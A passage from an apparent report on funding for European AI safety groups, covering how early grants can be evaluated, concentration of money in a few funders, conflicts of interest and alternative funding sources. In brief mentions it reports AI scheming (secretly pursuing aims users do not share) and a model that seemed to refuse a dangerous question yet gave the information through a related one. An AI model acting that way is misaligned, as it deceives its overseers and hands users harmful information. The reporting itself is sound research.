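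Popular projects also appear on several funders' lists. Open Philanthropy, SFF, Lightspeed's donors and Manifund can each report that they gave Apollo early support, so adding up their reports would count one forty-person organisation four times. Dividing the credit in proportion to the money avoids this, but it is misleading when one grant was essential and another merely welcome. Regrants made up 12 per cent of Apollo's known income in 2023, but they may have contributed much more or much less than that to its development.

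Later fundraising is an imperfect measure of what early grants achieved, though it is easy to find and comes in dollars. Manifund estimates that Apollo's seed round raised about $20 million, an amount Apollo has not published, and derives a roughly tenfold return. Even if the estimate is right, dividing it by the $2.75 million that Apollo is known to have raised in 2023 gives about sevenfold. More importantly, investors were buying a share of future profits, not the public benefit the donors had in mind. The price the company paid for the nonprofit's intellectual property would more directly measure what the grants had produced, though it would leave out research that Apollo had given away.

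Using later grants as the measure could also change what funders choose to support. A commenter on *When you donate can matter more than where* proposed that a large funder's grant should include money to repay the group's first backers. A donor who gave $50,000 would get it back when the group won $500,000 from Coefficient. *What happened to impact markets* discusses similar ideas, including a version in which early backers buy shares and large funders later pay for good work. Repayment would give small donors a reason to act quickly and help end the waiting game that delayed Apollo. But if repayment depends on a later grant, donors do best by guessing what Coefficient will like. A group whose work Coefficient undervalues would then be even less attractive to the small donors it depends on.

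### What a fair test would compare

To find out what early grants do, researchers would have to compare funded groups with similar unfunded ones. Comparing them with all rejected applicants would be unfair, because funders try to choose the better groups. The most informative cases are close to the funding cutoff, where a slightly larger budget or a different evaluator would have changed the decision. If the groups just above the cutoff did much better three years later than those just below it, the money was probably the reason.

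The S-process already produces the information needed to compare groups that received grants with those that nearly did, because the evaluators' curves show which applicants came close. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators share their own figures, provided they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it. A researcher would need the cooperation of both evaluators and rejected groups, and the rejected groups have little reason to help. A funder could make the comparison more reliable by choosing at random among borderline applications, and would lose little by doing so if it could not tell them apart.

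Lightspeed may have accidentally run part of this experiment, because Lightcone probably rejected at first most of the 27 recipients who got nothing in the first tranche. Comparing them with groups that barely made the first tranche would show whether a delay of some months did lasting harm. It would be weaker evidence about the effect of never getting the money.

The study would also have to choose a measure of success before anyone saw the results. Survival is easy to check, but by that measure Timaeus, which disappeared into a merger, would count as a failure. It would also leave out Bloom, whose grant led to useful software and a senior government job but not to an organisation. It would be better to have specialists rate each team's work, including what the founders did elsewhere, without knowing who had received a grant. A founder who was refused a grant might do much the same research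 at the AI Security Institute, in which case the refusal would have had little effect, even though the proposed organisation never existed.

Such a study needs far more than twelve groups. Suppose that 40 per cent of refused groups close within three years and that grants cut this to 20 per cent, a large effect. A researcher would need about 80 groups on each side of the funding cutoff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. All 95 Lightspeed awards would just about fill the funded side, but many went to individuals or were far from the cutoff, so several funders would have to pool several years of decisions.

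A cheaper improvement would be for funders to publish complete lists of organisations at the start and check later what became of them. Catalyze ran its first incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024/25 and described all eleven participating organisations while most were still looking for money. Four were based in London, one of which also had a base in San Francisco. A fifth, TamperSec, was building security hardware for AI chips in Germany and expected to move to the San Francisco area. The published funding requests ranged from $50,000 to $2 million. Anyone can now check how many of the eleven raised the money, what they did with it, and whether the European ones stayed in Europe.

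Regrantors' public comments can serve the same purpose if they contain predictions. Abramovitch wrote in 2023 that he would bet on Apollo outperforming most other grants per dollar within 18 months to two years, though he admitted this would be very hard to measure. A forecast that Apollo would test an unreleased model for a major AI company by the end of 2024 would have been easy to check and would have come true.

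## Does dependence on a few funders shape what groups work on?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the field's known philanthropic money in 2025, and its preferences can affect what European groups do in three ways. It funds some kinds of work and not others (**selection**). Groups plan projects they think it will like (**anticipation**). It can attach conditions to a grant or stop funding a group (**control**). Selection is well documented. The evidence for anticipation is mostly grantees' own accounts, and the best-documented use of control is a funder's decision to stop funding whole subjects.

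### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants Coefficient recommends. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few subjects, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It said its leaders had too many things to attend to. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

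Good Ventures told the affected grantees but published no list, so people in the field had to piece one together. The table lists the AI-related categories that an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round named, in his words rather than Good Ventures'.

| Work reportedly dropped in 2024 | Example | Known change since |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-centre American policy work | Foundation for American Innovation | considered case by case since October 2025 |
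| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) | research on AI consciousness | open again since October 2025 |
| Other problems that would remain if AI systems were aligned | regulating explosive economic growth | some long-range strategy work considered case by case since October 2025 |
| The rationality community, which studies how to reason better | Lightcone, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | none announced |
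| Outreach to secondary-school students | Non-trivial | none announced |

Oliver Habryka suspected that his organisation, Lightcone, had lost support mainly for reputational reasons. Moskovitz thought this explanation was too narrow. Controversial grants also drained his energy and political influence and took time to defend, and he had less of these to spare than money. He had learned this from a 2019 grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city still associated Moskovitz with the campaign, although he had not voted for the district attorney. He had once considered giving a large endowment to an independent regranting organisation, but his staff convinced him that critics would hold him responsible for its grants too.

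Habryka objected that the odd subjects had helped bring other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, into the field. If he is right, a funder who drops those subjects to protect the field's reputation could also reduce the field's future funding.

Even a small withdrawal by Good Ventures can be large relative to what other funders give. Ten per cent of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 would be about $41 million, more than SFF gave that year. The SFF evaluator guessed that groups in the excluded or underfunded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get a grant in SFF's 2024 round. SFF gave more than $19 million in that round, exceeding its target of $5 million to $15 million, but still left funding gaps.

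### Which European groups were affected?

No European AI safety group seems to have said publicly that it lost a grant because of the exits. The exclusion of right-of-centre work probably mattered least in Europe. Open Philanthropy had paid Civita, a right-of-centre think tank in Norway, to develop aid policy with conservative lawmakers. When someone raised this funding in response to Habryka's complaint about political bias, he said the problem came from American polarisation and did not generally extend to other countries.

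Forethought in Oxford is a more likely case, because its work on superintelligent AI is close to the third category in the table. Five of Manifund's regrantors gave it $365,000 in February 2026, and one of them, Alexandra Bates, thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money. This doesn't show that Good Ventures had refused to fund it, and by then the foundation was again considering some work of this kind.

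Many European policy groups do not want to appear to be under an American organisation's influence. The SFF evaluator thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States went without some or all of Open Philanthropy's money for this reason. SaferAI could not take it either, according to Adam Gleave, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London did.

### Does the policy still hold?

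It holds only in part. In October 2025 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), announced the changes in the table. He did not think they made a large practical difference, because his staff could by then take a good project to other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year it began doing this on a large scale. In 2025, more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes came from donors other than Good Ventures.

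Other funders have also begun to support subjects that Good Ventures stopped funding. In 2026 Longview offered grants and fellowships for work on digital minds (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*).

Moskovitz's position on the rationality community has softened too, at least in practice. He was listed as giving $10 million through *Lightcone Commons* over its first year if the first round went well. At the standard rate of 3 per cent, Lightcone would earn up to $300,000 in fees on that money. The evaluators include a co-founder and the president of MIRI. Moskovitz has joined a platform on which he can't veto other donors' grants, but he can still decide which evaluators to trust with his share, so he won't necessarily fund everything he once dropped.

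Funders also select projects without explicitly excluding any. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* points out that much early funding starts with a funder's idea of what should exist, and the funder then looks for someone to build it. That works well for ideas the funder already has, but someone in Lisbon with a different idea has to find a funder who takes open applications, and even those funders have limits. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka complained that SFF had been "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allowed, although he had helped to build its process.

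### Choosing work that funders will like

An open call shows applicants what a funder wants. Coefficient Giving limited its AI governance call to six subject areas, so a group working on anything else had a reason to change its plans or describe them differently. Apart Research said in 2025 that organisations with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money, and that groups whose aim was funding should choose subjects with open calls. Apart at first did a good deal of work on the inner mechanisms of AI models. It later moved towards less crowded subjects, such as manipulative design in chatbots, and suspected that it received less attention within the field as a result.

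This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but Apart says it resisted. Nobody seems to have compared what European groups worked on before and after a funding call opened. Such a comparison would have to separate groups that changed direction from new groups that formed because of the call. A call is also meant to have some influence on what groups work on. If a funder is right that a subject is neglected, it should be pleased when people move into it.

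Apart wishes it had spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, which suggests that being nearby also helps. It chose San Francisco as one site of its 2026 fellowship, though it is unknown whether funders influenced that choice. A group in Sofia or Warsaw still has an obvious reason to spend part of its travel budget on visits there.

Some applicants try to work out what funders want. Below Mowshowitz's article on Lightcone Commons, a reader asked whether applicants should study the projects that usually win, or whether that would count as gaming the system. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, which run a start-up programme in Berkeley, tell founders that it is an excellent time to start a company because "vast torrents" of charitable money will come from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Charities could spend that money on the companies' services. The founders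 are choosing a legal form, and perhaps a product, partly on the basis of grants that nobody has made yet.

### Conditions and withdrawals

Rethink Priorities, the American charity that once acted as Apollo's fiscal sponsor, gives the clearest account of what happens when a funder withdraws. Good Ventures had paid for much of the charity's research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals in the 18 months before it withdrew. Another foundation then agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also thought it had lost significant funding for research on digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative.

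Good Ventures left the subject, so Rethink Priorities could not have kept the money by doing better research or reaching different conclusions. It would be much more worrying if a funder punished a grantee for its opinions, but there is little proof behind the complaints about this. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which would have given groups more funders to approach. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that this might have happened. Habryka also reported that Moskovitz's decisions had made Open Philanthropy's staff more cautious about what they said and did. Moskovitz accepted this, though he had not intended it. Remmelt Ellen has a similar suspicion about AI Safety Camp, with no better evidence.

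Ordinary grant terms probably restrict European groups more often than disputes of this kind do. A ban on lobbying or a budget tied to one project limits a group's work throughout the grant, whatever the funder thinks of the group's views. No European group is publicly known to have changed a research finding because a philanthropic funder told it to.

### When the people choosing grants have interests of their own

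Regrantors may compete with applicants as well as know them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo in London, planned to use his regranting budget for individuals studying scheming, which Apollo also studies. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its users don't share. Hobbhahn is unusually well qualified to judge this research, but he could also hire the people he funds or compete with any group they start. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave about $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". His first name in the title suggests that he was supervising it.

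Manifund checks such grants more strictly, and some regrantors disclose their own connections. For example, when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, she said her employer was working with it on new projects.

On Lightcone Commons, five of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round co-founded or hold senior posts at organisations that raise money from donors. None of those organisations is European. Evaluators decide who may read their assessments, but Lightcone encourages them to show their work to all the donors and to one another, so that someone can challenge a recommendation that favours a friend. This protects donors better than applicants, who can't correct mistakes in assessments they haven't seen.

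### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

The conflict is more serious when a group tests or criticises the company that its donor partly owns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at roughly $130 billion. A 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would therefore cost the foundation $1.3 billion, about five times the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give for AI safety in 2026. The foundation's board is also almost identical to the company's.

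When the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's new structure in October 2025, they attached oversight conditions and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, some philanthropic leaders thought the foundation's early giving did little to settle doubts about its independence.

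The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants went to American community groups rather than AI safety organisations. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 organisations. Several belonged to a coalition that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. A foundation that wanted only friendly grantees would probably not have chosen them, though the grants might also make these critics friendlier. What the groups say about OpenAI over the next few years will be better evidence of the funding's influence than the choice of grantees.

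SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, has given the most detailed account of how a group handles this conflict. In 2026 it accepted $17.2 million from the foundation for a system that detects new outbreaks. Another part of SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's. The two parts have separate leaders and budgets, the testing team has published a conflict-of-interest policy, and the grant gives OpenAI no formal control over what SecureBio's staff can say. In April, while the foundation was still deciding on the grant, the testing team published serious concerns about GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model appeared to decline a dangerous question but then gave the information by answering a closely related one.

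The SecureBio employee who negotiated the grant still worried that judgements might gradually become kinder without anyone asking for it. He also pointed out that companies usually pay for tests of their own models, as OpenAI did in this case, which is a closer financial tie than the grant. A small European group would find it harder to copy SecureBio's arrangements, because with four staff it can't have one team that takes the money and another that does the testing.

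Apollo, which now tests AI companies' models, had a potential conflict of interest in 2023, when its two largest regrants came from Anthropic employees distributing another donor's money. Manifund now invites employees of AI companies to give their own money, which ties the gift more closely to the company. If someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares gave $100,000 to a testing group, and a bad result lowered the share price by 1 per cent, they would lose another $100,000.

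Employees of AI companies may also be the people who most want tough tests, because they know the risks. Some will fund groups that others avoid. After reading about the gaps that Good Ventures had left, one holder of OpenAI shares decided to sell $200,000 more of them than planned in order to donate. If donors publicly disclosed their employer and shareholdings, readers could judge such gifts for themselves. Manifund names its regrantors, but this is not much help to readers who don't know where those people work.

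### Does this money steer European AI policy?

The most direct criticism in Europe concerns the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. He described their concern with catastrophes as competing with an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and thought the concern with catastrophes was gaining influence over how the Commission would regulate companies.

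That claim is about officials' backgrounds and ideas, and it is weaker evidence of a funder's influence than a salary would be. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) found such salaries in Washington, where Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

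The Commission has described the safety unit differently, though in answer to another question. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit's head also has a conventional background for the post, with two decades in digital policy according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Neither fact rules out links to effective altruism, since people with these backgrounds can also belong to the movement.

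Earlier criticism concerned the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Elon Musk has supported. According to News.am's summary of a Politico report, the institute influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act. Some people worried that it was distracting lawmakers with unlikely dangers, while others in Brussels praised it as pragmatic. Most agreed that it was effective. Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to the institute, which counts against the suspicion that donors from the technology industry always fund what the industry wants.

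Companies were lobbying over the same law, often in the opposite direction. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how the French AI company Mistral put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. He helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the act. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. It told the Dutch research group SOMO that it was "reductive" to treat funding as proof of a lack of independence, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

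Groups that depend on money from Coefficient or Tallinn can make the same defence, and it is partly right. People who already fear a catastrophe look for funders who share that fear, so their agreement doesn't show that the funders bought their opinions. But funding can still change the debate. Suppose that 20 founders want to work on catastrophic risks from AI and another 20 on discrimination by AI, and that donors fund ten of those working on catastrophic risks and two of those working on discrimination. Officials will then meet five times as many founders who worry about catastrophes as founders who worry about discrimination, even though all of them are sincere. Critics who look for hidden instructions from donors may miss this simpler effect. Whether the imbalance is harmful depends on how likely the catastrophes are, which the two sides already disagree about.

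The think tanks that avoid American money seem to accept that appearances matter. Refusing American money removes one objection, but they then have to persuade one of the much smaller funders, and may come to depend on Jaan Tallinn instead of Dustin Moskovitz.

### Are a few experts better than many amateurs?

The best argument for having few funders is that grantmaking is difficult. Mowshowitz expects many new donors when employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can sell their shares, most of them busy people with expertise in other fields. He thinks that without guidance they will choose safe and familiar organisations, overlook small or strange ones, be taken in by skilled self-promoters, or put off giving for years. A three-person group in Prague could do worse with a hundred such donors than with one expert who understood its work.

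He also argues for having several expert funders, warning that large regranting organisations tend to make the same mistakes. In an invented example, an expert funder refuses 30 per cent of good groups and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones, while an uninformed donor in effect accepts half of each.

| Who decides | Good groups that nobody funds | Bad groups that somebody funds |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
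| Three experts who copy the first | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Three experts who judge separately | 3 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Three uninformed donors | 13 per cent | 88 per cent |

Adding independent experts as funders gets nearly all the good groups funded, but it also leads to more bad grants. Adding uninformed donors gets many good groups funded too, but these donors fund almost everything else. Three independent experts are clearly better than one if a bad grant only wastes money, but a single careful funder looks more attractive if a bad policy group can discredit the others in Brussels.

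Experts also need time to use their knowledge. SFF asks its evaluators for about 30 hours of work, and in 2026 they had more than 200 applications to assess, which left about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz sometimes worked several times the requested hours and still felt short of time. He thought the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, even though better software had helped. In nine minutes, an evaluator can recognise a group they already know, but can hardly understand an unfamiliar one in a country whose politics they don't follow.

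When Good Ventures made its exits, Berger called the field's dependence on that one funder a structural risk. He thought more donors would also make things easier for Good Ventures, which was spending time and energy dealing with being so much larger than other donors.

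## What other money can a European group raise?

A group that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving can apply to governments and to foundations with other aims, sell services, take investment or collect small donations. Groups often don't need contacts in AI safety to get this money. But much of it can be spent only on specified work, and some arrives after the group has done the work.

### British public money

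In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. Governments, companies and foundations contributed, and by February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 of them, which was 59 per cent of the shortlist but fewer than one in thirteen of all applications. It rejected most of the unsuccessful applicants at the first stage, which used a shorter form.

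If all the money goes to those 60 projects, the average is £450,000, enough to fund a four-person group for well over a year. But competition was strong. Winners came from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The three projects the institute described belong to a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to economists at Yale and MIT, and to researchers at Stanford. Institutes tend to highlight famous winners, so the other 57 projects may include many lesser-known teams.

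Teams of one or two people could apply to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and the institute would usually match independent researchers with an organisation to receive the grant. However, applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to get money, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute welcomed non-technical research that fitted its priorities. A group like Geodesic in Cambridge could compete for this money, but ML4Good could not have used it to pay for a bootcamp.

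In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. A group that had counted on the second round would have had to find other funding at short notice, much as Apart did when the LTFF ran short of money.

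The institute has also run two schemes with smaller grants. The first, the Challenge Fund, received £5 million from the UK government and opened in March 2025 to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. The second gave seed grants of up to £200,000 to 20 projects on the risks of using AI in places such as hospitals and financial markets, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

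Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, has more money but narrower interests. Its Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million to develop ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely. New teams can apply at any time, and ARIA promises awards every quarter in *Funded projects*. ARIA also gives riskier ideas initial seed funding of up to £500,000. University researchers lead seven of the eleven projects in one portfolio in ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, and the projects' subjects include DNA signatures and underwater robots. A small group with a cryptographer might fit one of these programmes, but a policy group in Paris would have little relevant work to propose.

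### Getting paid after the work is done

The Alignment Project pays monthly **in arrears**, so a group spends its own money first and claims it back. Suppose a project costs £25,000 a month. The group pays January's salaries in January, reports on the work in early February and, if the funder takes about four weeks to pay, gets January's money at the end of February. By then it has also paid February's salaries, so it needs £50,000 of its own to run a project the government has agreed to fund in full. It gets the last of this money back only after the project ends.

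A group can ask for one payment in advance, but the AI Security Institute grants this only in exceptional cases. The Institute also checks applicants' finances and stops an application if it finds their finances unstable. A group with enough cash for six weeks might fail this check, or pass it and then run out of money before the first payment. General support from a philanthropic funder can solve both problems, because it gives the group savings to spend on the project until the Institute pays.

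The paperwork is heavier than for most philanthropic grants. The group must support every salary claim with a full audit trail, which usually means timesheets. It typically has a monthly call with a researcher from the AI Security Institute, reports against agreed milestones, and writes a final evaluation. If it cannot finish the project, the funders may ask for part of the money back unless it has a good reason. According to the institute's *How to apply*, its standard agreement is not negotiable. Coefficient's reporting terms are much lighter, even for foreign grantees.

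The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration, but not lobbying, staff training or equipment meant to outlast the project. Other public schemes require **co-financing**, which means the grant covers only part of the cost and the recipient finds the rest. The UK government's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot application grant funding agreement example* sets out strict terms for a scheme that helped businesses train their staff and was unrelated to AI safety. The scheme paid at most half the cost of a course, and only after the business had sent in its evidence. On the same terms, a small group with a €100,000 project would have to raise €50,000 from other sources and cover the other €50,000 until it was reimbursed.

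### European Union grants and contracts

The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, mostly funds consortia, and a typical project needs at least three organisations from three countries. Groups in Britain and Switzerland can take part. Grants are often worth several million euros over two to four years. Nonprofits can claim up to 100 per cent of their direct costs, plus a flat 25 per cent of most of those costs for overheads. The Commission also pays an advance at the start, so the terms suit a group without savings better than the British ones do.

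Getting this funding is difficult. Applicants write long proposals with their partners, then wait up to five months for a result and up to three more for a signed agreement. Few groups with four staff could lead a consortium, because the leader also has to collect the partners' reports and accounts. Joining one led by a university is more realistic. ACS is better placed to do this than most small groups because it is part of Charles University. For training groups, Erasmus+ is more accessible. It has paid for some of ML4Good's bootcamps, and it also offers small partnerships a fixed sum of €30,000 or €60,000.

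The Commission's AI Office also buys help through tenders, in which the buyer defines the task and pays for what the contractor delivers. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, split into six parts. The subjects included chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Bidders usually have to prove that they have enough staff, experience and income, so a small group would probably join a larger bidder or work as its subcontractor. A contract can give the group influence over how the AI Office tests models, but it may also make the group more reluctant to criticise the office, especially if the group hopes for another contract.

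### Foundations with other aims

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations for organisations that deal with AI's effects on rights and social justice. Since 2020 it has supported more than 60 organisations in 27 countries. In its latest round, 24 existing grantees applied for renewal and 14 succeeded, according to the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. The 14 share €1.8 million over two years, and eight of them can receive unrestricted money.

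The two-year grants range from €77,000 to €200,000. The median is €120,000, or €5,000 a month, which is roughly one salary. Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch organisation that examines automated decisions for discrimination, said an earlier grant had allowed it to hire more full-time staff. Two years of guaranteed funding are valuable to a group of that size. But this round was open only to groups the fund already supported, so a newcomer would have had to wait for another call.

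Funders concerned with catastrophic risk ask how an organisation would help prevent a future disaster, whereas the European AI & Society Fund is more interested in the harm AI is doing now and who suffers from it. Its grantees are challenging border surveillance in Greece, hidden algorithms in Spanish public services and the energy use of data centres. One of them, European Digital Rights, also wants to campaign against "AI hype", and its members might well consider some warnings about superintelligence to be hype.

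The two sides do overlap on the EU's AI Act. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*, the Ada Lovelace Institute has €80,000 to work on the law with the AI Office and other EU institutions. The consumer group ANEC is using its grant to influence the technical standards that companies will follow. Algorithm Audit will develop a way to test chatbots that public bodies use to answer citizens' questions. A small AI safety group could do any of this work and might reasonably apply for a grant in a future round. It would have a harder time getting one if its main concern was an AI system escaping human control.

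None of the groups in this report's opening table is among the 14. The nearest known case of a group with links to both sides is AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms. It was on SFF's list in 2023, and its work would fit with that of the European AI & Society Fund's grantees. It is unclear whether any group holds grants from both sides at the same time, and doing so could be awkward. Some rights organisations regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction, and their partners might question why a coalition member takes Jaan Tallinn's money.

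In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation ran a funding call with Macroscopic that was a closer match for policy groups worried about catastrophic risk. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first form took under an hour, and applicants could expect a decision within eight weeks. The call closed on 23 October.

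The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, runs a hub in Berlin for projects that use AI in science or safety. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited applications for grants, office space and computing until 31 October 2026, and gave priority to people who would work at a hub in person. Earlier awards under its *Secure AI Grant* typically ranged from $10,000 to more than $300,000, and the institute aimed to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. For two researchers already living in Berlin, a free desk and computing could be worth more than a small cash grant.

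The table compares the main grants. The decision times are the funders' own targets. The Challenge Fund's terms come from the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, and the fund's 2025 timetable may no longer apply.

| Source | Size | Length | Pays for | Time to decision | Who can realistically win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1M | usually 6–24 months | alignment research | 8–10 weeks from the deadline | experienced researchers; now closed |
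| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | not published | AI security and safety research | up to 10 weeks | universities and research nonprofits |
| ARIA seed funding | up to £500,000 at first | not published | speculative research on ARIA's subjects | not published | scientists and technical companies |
| Horizon Europe | often several million euros, shared | 2–4 years | joint research | about 5 months, then up to 3 for the agreement | universities and their partners |
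| European AI & Society Fund | €77,000 to €200,000 | 2 years | work on rights and accountability, some general support | not published | existing grantees in the latest round |
| Astralis and Macroscopic | mostly $100,000 to $2M | not published | work on middle powers | within 8 weeks | policy groups and researchers; now closed |
| Foresight Institute | typically $10,000 to over $300,000 | not published | safety and science projects | about 8 weeks from the deadline | people who can work in Berlin or San Francisco |

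### Customers, companies and investors

A group that tests AI models can sell its tests. It doesn't have to apply for this income, and it can spend any profit as it likes. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each decides who gets access before release. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may lose the next contract and the chance to examine the next model. The safest contracts specify what the group may publish, even if the company dislikes the findings.

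Companies can distance themselves somewhat from the testers by paying into a shared fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in late 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, alongside Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. In 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research received one of the grants for work on detecting scheming by AI agents. The average grant was over $450,000, which could support a small team for a year.

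The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the fund, but it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over. Applicants now deal with an organisation that belongs to the firms whose products they test, although this does not prove that the firms influence the choice of grantees.

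Public schemes can include company money too. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money does not influence how projects are selected. But the scheme's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so grantees should find out whose money they are getting. Even so, a company has much less power over a group whose grant passes through a government panel than over one whose contract it can decline to renew.

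Company sponsorship usually affects a group's independence less, because the sums are small. A firm that provides computing time for a hackathon gets its name on the website, and the organisers can find another sponsor if the firm withdraws. For the same reason, sponsorship is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

Selling services can also make a group ineligible for some public funding. Under British subsidy law, an organisation that sells goods or services on a market may count as an enterprise, even if it does other work for the public benefit. The Alignment Project could turn away an enterprise that had received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three fiscal years. The limit generally does not apply to universities and nonprofits, but a nonprofit that plans to sell tests should first ask whether it would.

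Investors can provide far more than most clients, as Apollo found when it became a company in 2026. New groups now consider investment from the start. When Catalyze Impact introduced Wiser Human, a two-founder group in London, the founders expected to form a nonprofit but were still looking at commercial options. The Alignment Project offered companies venture capital for a stake in the business, but warned that investment might bring extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive results.

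A company with shareholders eventually has to earn them a return. If its most useful safety research has no buyer, the founders need either investors patient enough to let them do it anyway or a separate source of grants. Foresight accepts applications from companies but asks them to explain why they need a grant, and other funders are likely to ask the same. Investment is not an option for groups with nothing to sell, such as one that runs a free course for students in Sofia.

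### Small donors

Small donations usually count as general support, and a group can survive losing any one small donor. If 100 people each give €50 a month, they pay for about one member of staff, and losing one of them cuts that income by 1 per cent. Finding 100 such donors is hard, as the slow start to Apart's appeal suggests.

Tax relief can make such gifts go further if the group has the right legal status. The rules in four countries are, in outline:

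| Country | Relief on a gift | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | the charity claims another 25p for each £1 (Gift Aid) | the donor must have paid enough tax |
| France | 66 per cent off the donor's tax bill, so €100 costs €34 | gifts up to 20 per cent of taxable income |
| Germany | the donor deducts the gift from taxable income; at a 42 per cent tax rate, €100 costs €58 | gifts up to 20 per cent of income |
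| Netherlands | the donor deducts the gift from taxable income | ordinary gifts count only above 1 per cent of income, up to 10 per cent |

A Dutch donor who earns €60,000 and gives €500 saves no tax, unless the donor has agreed to give regularly for at least five years. Campaigning groups can lose their charitable status, as the anti-globalisation network Attac did in Germany because the authorities considered its work too political. PauseAI or ControlAI might meet the same objection there.

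EU countries have to treat a charity in another member state like one of their own if it meets the same conditions, but somebody has to prove that it does. National effective-giving organisations can spare donors this work. They recommend charities, collect the gifts, issue a receipt that the local tax office accepts, and pass the money on. Effektiv Spenden's support for CeSIA suggests that a group can raise substantial money this way even from donors in another country. Similar organisations exist in France, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. Most concentrate on causes with measured results, such as malaria nets, so a new AI safety group would first have to persuade them to list it.

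### A budget with three sources

Research on other nonprofits found that more varied income gave them only a small advantage. A hypothetical five-person group illustrates one possible reason. It spends €40,000 a month and has a general support grant from a foundation, a public project grant and a contract to test AI models.

| Monthly cost | General support | Public grant | Testing contract | Total |
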